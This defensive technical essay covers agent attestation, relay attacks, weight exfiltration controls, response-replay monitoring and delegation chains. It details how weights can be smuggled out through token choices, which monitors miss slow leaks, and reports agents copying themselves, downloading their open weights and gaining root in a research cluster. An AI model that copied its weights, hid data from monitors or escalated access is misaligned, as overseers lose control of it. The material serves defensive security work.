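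The performance overhead is moderate. Checking a new instance takes about 0.19 seconds. Applications can tune the counter interval, which ranged from 1 to 281 milliseconds, to trade speed against protection from rollback. Sending updates in larger batches cut the slowdown for file storage and logs from 8–10% to about 2.5%, though a crash can then lose the most recent batch or two. The larger drawback is that CVM-Store does not support live migration, in which a cloud provider moves a running virtual machine to another server without stopping it. For SGX enclaves, *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes a trusted orchestrator that lets an enclave's state move only once, to one verified machine.

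Any register must also handle an instance that stops responding. It may have crashed, or it may be running normally behind a broken network link. If the register admits a replacement immediately, there may be two instances. If the old instance's credentials last ten minutes, the register can safely admit the replacement after ten minutes, but the service is down until then. Waiting does not work for decryption keys, which never expire.

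A register counts only the instances that ask to join. If somebody runs the agent's harness and weights on another server and never requests the disk key, the register has no record of that copy. The operator can therefore conclude that only one instance has received this authority, but other instances may exist.

### A genuine report from another machine

Even a report from the right kind of machine, with a fresh nonce, may not come from the machine at the other end of the connection. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) calls this a cuckoo attack. A user wants to check her computer for malicious software before she types in a password. Malicious software already on the computer forwards her check to a second computer that the attacker owns. The second computer has a genuine security chip and runs approved software, so its report is correct. She accepts the report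 and types her password into the infected computer.

The attack works because the manufacturer's certificate shows only that a key belongs to some genuine chip, and nothing connects that chip to the computer in front of the user. Disconnecting that computer from the network during the check does not prevent the attack, because the attacker physically has the second computer and can extract its key in advance. The malicious software can then use the key to produce the answers on the disconnected computer.

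Parno concluded that the user needs a secure channel to the chip in her own computer. A special port wired directly to the chip could provide one, and so could authentic information about the chip's key from somebody she trusts, such as a hash that the manufacturer prints on the case.

For an AI agent, the equivalent case is a copy on an unapproved server that forwards a service's challenge to the original. The measurements in the answer would be correct, so a service that checks the report and then trusts the connection would be trusting the copy. Deployment B is partly protected because its key service encrypts each secret to a public key inside the report, so the copy could not read a secret meant for the original.

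### Tying the report to the connection

The remedy in principle is to include in the report a value unique to the current encrypted connection. Suppose the copy has one connection to the service and another to the original. The original's report would contain the value from its connection with the copy. That value would not match the one from the copy's connection with the service, so the check would fail.

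Choosing that value is difficult. Most services encrypt connections with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. The IETF has set up a working group called SEAT to add attestation to TLS. Its charter requires evidence that is bound to the connection and fresh each time, without changes to TLS's existing messages. Participants disagree about when the evidence should arrive. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) proposes sending it during the handshake, while a rival IETF draft proposes sending it afterward.

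Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) that the first approach is unsafe. They modelled seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake in ProVerif, a tool that searches security protocols for attacks, and found that a relay could defeat all seven. The flaw has a public identifier, CVE-2026-33697, and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. They propose attesting after the handshake instead and tying the evidence to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share.

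The attack does not need physical access, but the analysis assumes that the attacker has obtained a short-lived private key from the attested workload. That key would be hard for an outsider to get, but easier for a copy of the agent, because an original that can read the key can hand it over. The operator should keep this key out of the agent's reach, like the credentials in the proxy.

Because of these findings, an earlier draft for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July 2026, and in September the vendor Privasys moved two of its products to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues, who are one side in the dispute, consider the implementations by Edgeless Systems and Meta still vulnerable. Sheffer's draft was revised in August. Sardar also maintains an individual draft from July, *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026), which collects the opinions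 of the group's participants to build consensus. There is no finished standard yet, so an operator has to ask each vendor which method its product uses.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a third design, which works without changes to the application. It ties the report to the public number that the server contributes to the key exchange, after confirming that the number belongs to a live connection on that machine. Sardar and colleagues consider a shared secret necessary, and this number isn't one. The design seems to depend on the matching private number never leaving the protected machine.

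A sound binding proves to the service that its connection ends inside the attested machine. But the agent on that machine can still relay messages to and from a copy elsewhere, or sign requests on the copy's behalf.

### What a reply time can show

A service can also limit how far away a machine is by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, and the message has to go there and back, so

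distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a reply arrives 1 millisecond after the request, the signal covered at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the machine is at most 150 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 kilometres. The 150-kilometre limit is safer against a determined opponent, who could use a radio link, which is faster than fibre.

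Time the machine spends preparing its answer loosens the limit on how far away it could be. Parno rejected timing in 2008 because security chips took half a second or more to sign a message. In half a second, a signal in fibre can travel 50,000 kilometres and back, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented GPUs. In one test, they timed connections from a machine supposedly in Sofia to 30 servers at known locations. The tightest distance limit was 3,168 kilometres, so the test could not rule out Reykjavik. For another machine, they used measurement devices from RIPE Atlas, a public worldwide network. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometres of it in fibre. Combining 168 devices placed the machine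 within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. They discarded one more device because its registered location was wrong.

A fast reply is evidence that a machine is close to a trusted landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away, because whoever runs the machine can always add a delay. A reply after 50 milliseconds may come from another continent or from the same street. Timing replies therefore can't prove that a machine is outside a forbidden area.

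A fast reply may also come from the wrong device, since somebody could place a small relay near the landmark to answer the timing messages and do the real work elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay propose identifying the GPU by tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory, which a relay could not reproduce. But in the RIPE Atlas test, the timed replies came from the machine's network connection, not from the GPU, so a relay at the claimed site could perhaps have answered them. In a stronger test, the attested hardware would sign each timed challenge with a key held inside it, quickly enough to keep the limit useful.

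*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes something similar for export controls, with AI chips that authenticate themselves to landmark servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) predicts that the result will be precise only to the level of a country, unless a landmark is very close. That may be good enough for export controls, but the operator of deployment B needs to know who can open the server's case. Even a circle with a radius of 44 kilometres covers about 6,000 square kilometres, which is too large an area to show that.

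### Tying a report to a known data centre

Because physical attacks can produce false reports, several groups have looked for a way to show that a machine is in a well-secured building. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" as the general term for cryptographic proof that hardware is in an identifiable provider's facility.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, Data Center Execution Assurance, built on Intel servers at Google. It combines the processor's report with a statement from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified. Both record the software the virtual machine started with, and the verifier checks that the records match and come from the same physical machine. This is meant to stop an attacker from pairing a genuine report from a server at home with a genuine statement from a server in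 the cloud.

The verifier has to trust the data centre's operator. Rezabek and colleagues justify this by arguing that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This argument is reasonable for a large cloud company but weaker for a small host with one important customer. The design also does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, whose reports cover only what was in memory at launch.

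Google now offers a simpler check for virtual machines on Intel's TDX, described in its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. The certificate that accompanies each report contains a number unique to the processor, which anyone can look up in a public registry to see whether the processor belongs to Google and which zone it is in. Google also adds to the report a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's instance number.

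The registry helps against reports forged with a key extracted from a server that isn't Google's, because that server's processor number will not be in Google's registry. The instance number helps against cloning, because a second virtual machine started from the same image should have a different number, even on the same processor. An operator who relies on the instance number has to trust Google to assign the numbers honestly. The number identifies the virtual machine but doesn't show how old its data is, so it doesn't replace a counter service.

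Flashbots, a blockchain company that has added Google's check to its verification software, would prefer a method that any hosting provider could adopt. Intel has designed one, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a provider signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported earlier in 2026 that Intel had not yet released the tools for this, and that nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. But Microsoft already provides a certificate showing that a virtual machine on an AMD server is running in Azure.

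An alliance also called Proof of Cloud has people inspect a server and confirm that a particular provider controls it. This requires no cooperation from Intel or AMD, but somebody has to check every processor individually. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead has an organisation endorse its own machines. It argues that this also reduces the danger from relayed reports, because attackers can no longer use a machine in their own possession.

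### Whether one chip can stand for one agent

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry that would base an agent's identity on that of a processor or security chip with a key that nobody can copy. The registry is modelled on the internet's domain name system, with registrars that would check an agent's hardware and issue its identity. The proposal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and it has no IETF endorsement. Drake's company, 1id.com, already issues such identities.

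The April version of the draft sorts identities into five tiers by the hardware behind them:

| Tier | Where the key is | Protection against one party creating many identities |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in the computer | Highest |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | High |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor, as in Apple's devices | Medium |
| Virtual | A security chip simulated by the hypervisor | Medium, but none against whoever runs the hypervisor |
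| Declared | Ordinary software | Lowest |

Within each part of the registry, one device can support at most one identity, so anyone who wants a thousand hardware-backed identities there has to buy a thousand devices. This is a sensible defence against floods of fake accounts, for example on an email service, but it is less effective against somebody who needs only five accounts.

The rule limits the number of identities, not agents. A hundred copies of a harness on one server could all use the same security chip and appear under one name. One identity can also cover several chips, since the draft lets an agent register several devices. In any case, the agent's harness and model may run on different machines.

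The chip also stays behind when the agent moves to another server. The copy there cannot use the old key directly, which is useful, but whatever software runs next on the original machine may be able to. An operator could replace the model, the prompt and the memory and still keep the identity, which the draft treats as permanent, and its good reputation.

Drake accepts part of this limitation, comparing the registry to a birth certificate office and leaving other services to judge behaviour. A relying party can treat such an identity as evidence that a request involved a particular device. To conclude that the request came from a particular agent, the relying party also needs evidence about the software on that device and some control over how many instances can use the key.

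### Deployments A and B

In deployment A, the company cannot prove that only one instance of its coding agent exists, and for most work it has no reason to try, because replicas are normal. It should instead make sure that running extra instances brings no advantage. The service that carries out an action should enforce any limit on spending, deletions or releases and keep one running total for all instances, so that two clones would share a single $1,000 budget. For the few actions that need a single actor, such as releasing software to customers, the repository or build system can give one session at a time an exclusive permission that expires after a few minutes.

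The company should accept the agent's requests only from machines it has enrolled, preferably those with a key in hardware. Reply times add little evidence of location, because a copy on a compromised machine in the same building would answer as quickly as the original.

Deployment B can come fairly close to tying authority to one virtual machine in one known place. The operator should send secrets only to a key pair the virtual machine created at startup, refuse a second request until the first instance is gone, and keep a counter outside the machine. The key service should accept only listed processors or those that pass a provider's check, and vendors should tie attestation reports to the connection after the handshake. If this all works, a cloned or relocated virtual machine gets no keys, and one restarted from an old disk cannot present its data as current.

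The drawback is that deployment B can no longer restart or scale up without approval. The operator can automate the approval, but the approval program then controls the number of instances, so the agent must not be able to change that program's records or send it instructions.

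## Whether the model weights can leave

A register of instances controls which instances receive keys, but it has no effect on a copy that never requests one. To run, such a copy still needs a harness, a computer with a suitable GPU, and the weights. Harnesses are mostly easy to obtain and anyone can rent a GPU, so the weights are usually the only part an owner can hope to keep in one place.

### What a copy loses and what it keeps

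If somebody copies deployment B's weights to a server in another country, the copy does not have the original's workload identity or the access that depends on it. Any service that requires attestation should therefore reject the copy.

The copy keeps everything the model can do by itself. It can write software, look for security flaws, and use any service that accepts an ordinary account, a password or a payment. How much authority it loses depends on how many services require attestation. Most of the services the agents reached in July apparently did not require it.

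The operator also loses control of the copy. Deleting a registration entry, blocking requests at a gateway or using a kill switch has no effect on the copy because it doesn't depend on those systems. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards gives a similar reason for protecting weights: a thief could run the model on outside hardware, beyond the company's monitoring. Attestation cannot stop a copy from running, though it can keep the copy out of particular services.

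### RAND's security levels

Developers usually describe the protection of weights in terms from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research institute RAND. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise as follows:

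| Level | Whom the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The article summarises a *Financial Times* report that relied on two unnamed people, so this is fairly weak evidence. But it is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 statement that nation-state attackers were out of scope for ASL-3.

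In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

The levels rank human attackers, and an AI agent's place among them is unclear. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reaching the top level, treats a model that tries to take its own weights as a kind of insider. Anthropic's report distinguishes basic insiders from sophisticated ones, who have or can request access to systems that process weights. An agent whose tools run on the machine that holds its weights would have that access, and Anthropic put sophisticated insiders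 out of scope too.

### Encrypting the weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a design in which the owner encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. A key service releases the key only to a trusted execution environment with a valid report, much as deployment B's key service does with other secrets. An agent could copy the encrypted file to another machine, but that machine would not get the key and so could not use the weights.

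This protection also depends on who can edit the key service's rules. Anyone who can edit them can grant themselves access, so an attacker who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account may need to change only one policy. The owner can avoid this by running their own key service on a separate machine or inside the trusted execution environment, but building a secure one is difficult.

The program that loads the model handles the decrypted weights, so it must not leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting everyone involved audit its source code. They also recommend a build process that produces an identical program each time, so that others can confirm the program matches the source. When the owner retires a version because of a security flaw, the key service must stop accepting it. Otherwise, an attacker could run the flawed version and still pass attestation.

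The design also covers the model only while it is answering requests. An unencrypted backup, or a copy left over from training, would defeat it.

For levels 4 and 5, RAND also asks that the trusted execution environment resist physical attacks, generate and store the key itself, and run only code that has been specified, audited and signed in advance. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise, so their products do not meet the first requirement. Thiergart and colleagues find similar gaps in AI chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, rely on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate their memory. Current chips also cannot prevent someone from leaking data by combining operations that are each permitted.

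OPAQUE, one of the companies behind TRACE, has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips. The demonstration may show how the format works, but it is not evidence that the protection works.

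### Fewer people and programs with access

Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the processor or GPU has to decrypt them to run the model. The owner therefore needs to limit who and what can reach the machines that decrypt them.

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also blocks unapproved programs on employees' devices. These are sensible measures against a stolen account, but they restrict people. A model server has to load the weights without someone approving it each time.

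According to the talk *Security*, by the SL5 standard's lead author, some model weights were still on researchers' own laptops.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. (These are much larger than SGX enclaves, which protect part of one program.) Each weight enclave is in a single building and runs only signed code that has passed testing. Work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training or answering requests, happens inside. When an AI model does research, its experiments run outside.

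That last rule is particularly useful for agents. The model receives and returns text, while the commands it writes run on another machine. An agent that takes full control of that machine still has to break into the enclave to reach its own weights. Such a takeover is realistic, since agents gained root on a machine in OpenAI's research cluster in July.

The draft standard does not yet include measures specifically against misaligned AI, although it anticipates that defences against foreign governments will overlap substantially with such measures. The standard is a plan for 2028 or 2029 and does not describe anything a developer has already built.

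### Limiting outgoing bandwidth

Weights are large, and an owner can use this against a thief by limiting how fast data can leave. The minimum time for a transfer is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

The table applies this to the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiment and to a one-terabyte model.

| Outgoing limit | 119 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
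| 1 gigabit per second | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 hours | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 11 days | 3 months |
| 100 kilobits per second | 110 days | 2.5 years |

A delay of hours or days helps only if someone notices the transfer in time to stop it. If an alarm goes off after ten minutes and somebody cuts the connection ten minutes later, only about 1.3% of the smaller model will have left at a limit of 10 megabits per second. Without an alarm, the thief will have the whole model the next day. Even a nine-day delay may be too short for a company that takes the median ten days to notice an intrusion.

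A delay of years can help even when nobody notices the theft, because the model may be out of date before the last part arrives. The SL5 draft aims for such a delay and calls for hardware that enforces the limit, so that an attacker who controls the software cannot raise it. Larger amounts of data would have to leave on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

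The limit on outgoing data has to apply to all the machines combined. If 100 servers may each send 10 megabits per second, together they can send a terabyte in a little over two hours. Rinberg and colleagues say that theft spread over many servers at once could happen too fast for people to intervene.

Anthropic called its own bandwidth controls "preliminary" in 2025 and did not publish the limits. It expected the controls eventually to make it very difficult to take weights undetected, and thought it might one day have to move weights to networks with no outside connections. In its announcement of the safeguards, Anthropic also said that introducing the controls forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. This knowledge is useful because nobody can spot unusual traffic without knowing what is normal.

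Thiergart and colleagues point out that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. An internal research model may need to send out very little, especially if the enclave removes the model's reasoning and sends only the final answers. But a public service that sends customers a terabyte of responses a day needs an average of about 93 megabits per second, and anyone who could use all of that capacity could copy out a one-terabyte model in a day.

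### Checking what the responses carry

An intruder who controls a model server can send the weights out without a separate connection by hiding pieces of the file in the model's ordinary responses. A language model often has several plausible options for the next word, so a program that chooses among them can encode data in text that still reads normally. Filters that look for long strings of numbers or improbable text would probably miss the hidden data.

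Rinberg and colleagues propose replaying the responses. The randomness in a model's choices comes from a starting number called a seed. The provider logs each request, response and seed. A separate, trusted server then runs a random sample of the requests through the same model with the same seeds, and checks whether it would have chosen the same tokens. This takes less computation than generating the responses, because the server can check all the tokens of a response at once.

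Honest servers' outputs do not match perfectly, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. An intruder can hide data among these mismatches, but Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, for one 30-billion-parameter model, their check would leave less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity usable. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

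That calculation limits how much can leak unnoticed, but it doesn't determine when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a simple rule, based on the earlier method, that raises an alarm at the first token it classes as dangerous. The rule raised an alarm on nearly every harmless stream of responses and never on the simpler of two attacks.

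Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many responses and gives a mismatch more weight when the two tokens were not nearly tied. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, provided the requests and software stay similar to those used to calibrate it. In tests on four models, it caught every simulated stream from an attacker who did not know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 responses.

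An attacker who knew the seeds was harder to catch. For one model, the monitor detected a leak of about 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 responses. For another, it detected nothing within 250 responses, even when the leak was 0.03 bits per token.

A leak that slow still makes a large model hard to steal. If a token is about four bytes of text, a terabyte of daily responses contains 250 billion tokens, which could carry a little under one gigabyte of hidden data a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take almost three years and stealing the 119-gigabyte model about four months, assuming the monitor never caught the leak.

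Neither replay nor a bandwidth limit can be relied on to contain a secret as small as an encryption key. A typical key has 256 bits, so at the same rate it would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. If the weights are stored elsewhere in encrypted form, their key needs to be kept in hardware that the model server's software cannot read.

Replay also assumes that the checking server and the logs are sound, that nobody can predict which responses it will check, and that the data has no other way out. Rinberg and colleagues note that the method also does not detect a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. If an agent read its weights file with a tool and included the contents in its answers, the trusted server would generate the same answers and find no discrepancy. Keeping the file where the agent's tools cannot reach it prevents this.

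### When nothing has to be taken

All these defences assume that the owner has the only copies. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no one needs to steal it. The SL5 author's talk covers only closed models and calls open weights "a whole other situation".

In the Palisade experiment, some agents downloaded the public weights instead of copying them from the original machine. Air and colleagues had not suggested this, and saw it most often with Claude Opus 4.6. Limiting outgoing traffic from the original machine would not have slowed these downloads, and encrypting the weights stored there would not have prevented them.

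A copy of an open-weight model still needs hardware, but not much. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the two GPUs for their largest Qwen model costs $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller models that succeeded needed one GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $25 to $50 a day. The owner of the machine running such a copy has the best chance of detecting it, because they may notice an unfamiliar model server or unexplained GPU activity.

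The developer of a closed model can lose some of its advantage even if the weights never leave, because others can train their own models on the closed model's responses, a practice called distillation. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Replay would not detect distillation, because the model did produce the responses.

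Knowledge of how to build a model can also leak, sometimes in ways a bandwidth limit can't prevent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can sometimes convey it.

A model that somebody distils or builds from leaked ideas has different weights, so it is not a copy of the original agent and has none of its credentials. To a relying party, it is another unknown program. But a plan that depends on nobody else having a comparable model will probably fail eventually, even if the weights never leave.

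### Deployments A and B

In deployment A, the weights are on the provider's servers, so the company can't protect or lose them. It should ask the provider which attackers its security is designed to stop, and should not assume that these include governments. Stealing the weights would not give a thief any more access to the company's repository.

The company's own concern is that its coding agent could install an open-weight model on a machine with a GPU. The company should keep the agent away from such machines unless the work requires them, and allow model downloads only where somebody has a reason for them.

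In deployment B, the model is public, so spending money to keep its weights from leaving would achieve nothing. Attestation is still worthwhile for protecting the customer data and keys.

If the operator has trained the model further on private data, the resulting weights are worth protecting. The operator should encrypt them and release the key only to listed processors, and changing the key service's rules should require two people. The model should run in a separate confidential virtual machine from the agent's tools. Hardware should limit outgoing traffic from the model's machine, and an alarm should go off well below that limit. If the model only has to return text, 1 megabit per second may be enough, and copying out a private 119-gigabyte model at that rate would take 11 days.

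Some operators store their additional training as a small add-on file and leave the public weights unchanged. The operator then has to estimate transfer time from the size of the add-on alone, because a thief can download the public weights. A 500-megabyte add-on could be transferred out in a little over an hour at 1 megabit per second. For a file that small, the operator has to rely mainly on encryption and on keeping the agent's tools from accessing it.

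## Tying authority to something other than the running program

A second copy of an agent inside the company's own cluster can pass most checks on identity, hardware and location, because it runs the same software on the same kind of machine. Those checks also don't restrict how an approved agent uses its access. Some researchers and industry groups therefore propose tying authority to the agent's actions, its configuration, the person responsible for it, or the resource it tries to use. All four approaches still rely on attestation, but to very different degrees.

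### What the agent does

Shared research computers run work as jobs, which a scheduler such as Slurm assigns to machines. AEGIS, the monitoring system from *Attestation is All You Need*, gives each agent's job a signed list of permitted behaviour. The list specifies which files the agent may use, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A person can write the list, from scratch or from a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS ties the list to the job number so that nobody can swap in a more permissive one.

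On each machine, a collector records from the kernel each time the agent opens a file, makes a connection or starts a program. Every second, the collector signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the list. The verifier also looks for patterns across the cluster. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards without permission to share, the verifier treats this as a possible hidden channel. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, withdraws its access to files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

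The researchers tested four ways of hijacking an agent that has valid credentials. They hid instructions in shared data, left them in a temporary folder that another user's job could reach, put them in the output of a compromised tool, and had several agents smuggle data out together. They ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected it every time, after a median of half a second. On recorded attacks, a filter for sensitive network traffic, file auditing and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four, while a monitor that checked every agent separately detected none.

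These results are promising, but the test was small and the researchers designed both the attacks and the defence. The half-second figure is mostly a result of starting each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. Typically, no more than 519 bytes left before detection, but a 1-gigabit connection could carry about 60 megabytes in half a second, far more than a set of passwords. In the controlled tests, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only with an optional list of known injection patterns, which is off by default.

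AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions. That result is encouraging but statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action, which would be unworkable for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

Monitoring behaviour is most useful when nothing else has changed, as when an approved agent obeys a hidden instruction and only its actions reveal it. But behaviour is a poor way to recognise a particular agent. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, put 24 multiple-choice questions about permitted actions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and both models gave the same 24 answers in each of three rounds. The test made agreement likely because the acceptable answer was always option A. However, competent models will tend to agree on any questions that have a right answer, so a well-behaved copy or substitute would pass a behavioural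 check.

AEGIS also has to map processes to jobs, and it trusts the kernel, the collector, the scheduler and the verifier. An agent with root on a machine could defeat the collector there, just as it could defeat a SPIRE node agent. No collector monitors a copy running outside the cluster.

### How somebody configured the agent

An agent can keep its name and certificate after somebody replaces its model or rewrites its instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a way to detect such changes in agents that work across organisations. Each organisation issues its agents a token that can record the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt. An agent whose token includes these details must attach a signed statement of its current model, tools and prompt to each request. The receiving organisation compares the statement with the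 token and refuses the request if they differ.

The researchers tested a simpler version of this check in a simulation, together with checks on identity, certificates and individual tool calls. They wrote each of 14 attacks in five wordings, ran each wording three times on each of five models, and used a panel of models to judge whether the defences had stopped each attempt. The table gives some of the results.

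| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with all blocking checks | Check mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the model | 0% | 100% | Configuration |
| Somebody alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% | Configuration |
| Somebody replaces a tool | 79% | 100% | Configuration |
| An outsider without a key makes a request | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| An agent repeats a completed transaction | 15% | 75% | Tool calls |
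| An agent orders a change to another organisation's records | 15% | 71% | Tool calls |
| Data contains a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% | None |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% | None |

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, and the configuration check accounted for 15 of those 41 percentage points. The overall figure depends on which attacks the researchers included, and they inferred some values instead of measuring them. On the 11 attacks they measured throughout, the share rose from 40% to 80%. The agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with the checks as without them (92% and 91%), and the checks added only about 174 microseconds to a request.

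The model swap is the best argument for this approach. The substitute model simply did the work, so monitoring for suspicious behaviour would not have detected it. A copied harness that switches to another model provider presents the same problem, and comparing it with registered values could reveal the switch.

That works only if the report is accurate. Nguyen and Husain state, "We do not measure binaries, containers, or the host". The report comes from the machine that runs the agent, so whoever controls that machine and has the signing key can run one model and report another. Their design also does not detect stolen keys. Hardware evidence that covers the weights and instructions, as Omega's does, would make such a false report much harder to produce.

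The simulation checked an agent's configuration only once, when a request first arrived, and did not check the agents that the request reached later. It identified a tool by its module and function names, so it would presumably miss altered code that kept both names. It also could not distinguish two instances with the same approved configuration, so both would pass.

### Who is responsible for it

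A company may care more about who authorised a request than about which program made it. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* and the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance both recommend delegation chains to trace that authorisation. A chain starts with a person or organisation, and permissions can shrink but not grow at each handover.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states the rule for a parent and a child precisely:

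- permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)
- scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent)
- budget(child) ≤ remaining budget(parent)
- expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Suppose Maria lets a coding agent change one repository and spend $500 on cloud computing until 6 p.m. The agent may let a test runner read that repository and spend $100 until 3 p.m., but not read a second repository or continue until 7 p.m.

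These conditions alone do not limit total spending. Five test runners with $500 each would all satisfy the budget condition if the agent had not yet spent anything, but together they could spend $2,500. *AOS* therefore adds that the combined budgets of all children running at the same time must not exceed what the parent has left.

There are two main ways to build a chain. With token exchange, the parent requests a narrower token from a central server each time, which makes revocation simpler but adds a delay. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the holder can add restrictions to a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This suits agents from different companies, but the issuer can no longer track which tokens exist.

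*Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in such systems a "largely unsolved" problem. If Maria withdraws the coding agent's permission, tokens it has already passed on may keep working. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends cancelling every delegation below a revoked one and limiting the length of chains. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes that the verifier check every link's signature, narrowing of permissions and revocation status, and never rely on an earlier result. This should work well as long as the verifier can get current revocation information, which is harder when the links belong to different companies.

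Another option is to limit how many times an agent can use a credential. A token that is valid for ten operations limits the damage even if revocation comes late. The service has to keep the count, because if each copy of the token had its own counter, two copies would allow twenty operations.

Designers also have to decide what happens to the rest of a chain when one agent comes under suspicion. The test runner may still have a valid, narrow permission after somebody hijacks the coding agent that gave it instructions. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that a system needs an explicit rule on whether to restrict agents further down the chain before revoking their credentials. VERA, a design described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain to it remains valid. If the test runner also worked for Maria's colleague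 Omar, it could continue his work. That is sensible when only Maria's chain is compromised, but it would be a mistake if the test runner itself were compromised.

Narrowing permissions has wide support but has been tested little. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a design intuition shared by a few early sources. The paper also finds no settled way to describe a task precisely enough for a machine and still clearly enough for users to understand.

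The main strength of delegation is that nobody has to count programs. However many sub-agents the coding agent starts, none can exceed the authority Maria granted, and somebody is answerable for the result. But the delegation chain only identifies whose authority a program is using, so a copy that has both the token and its private key presents the same chain as the original. Delegation therefore does not replace attestation or protected storage, which are both needed to keep the key with one workload.

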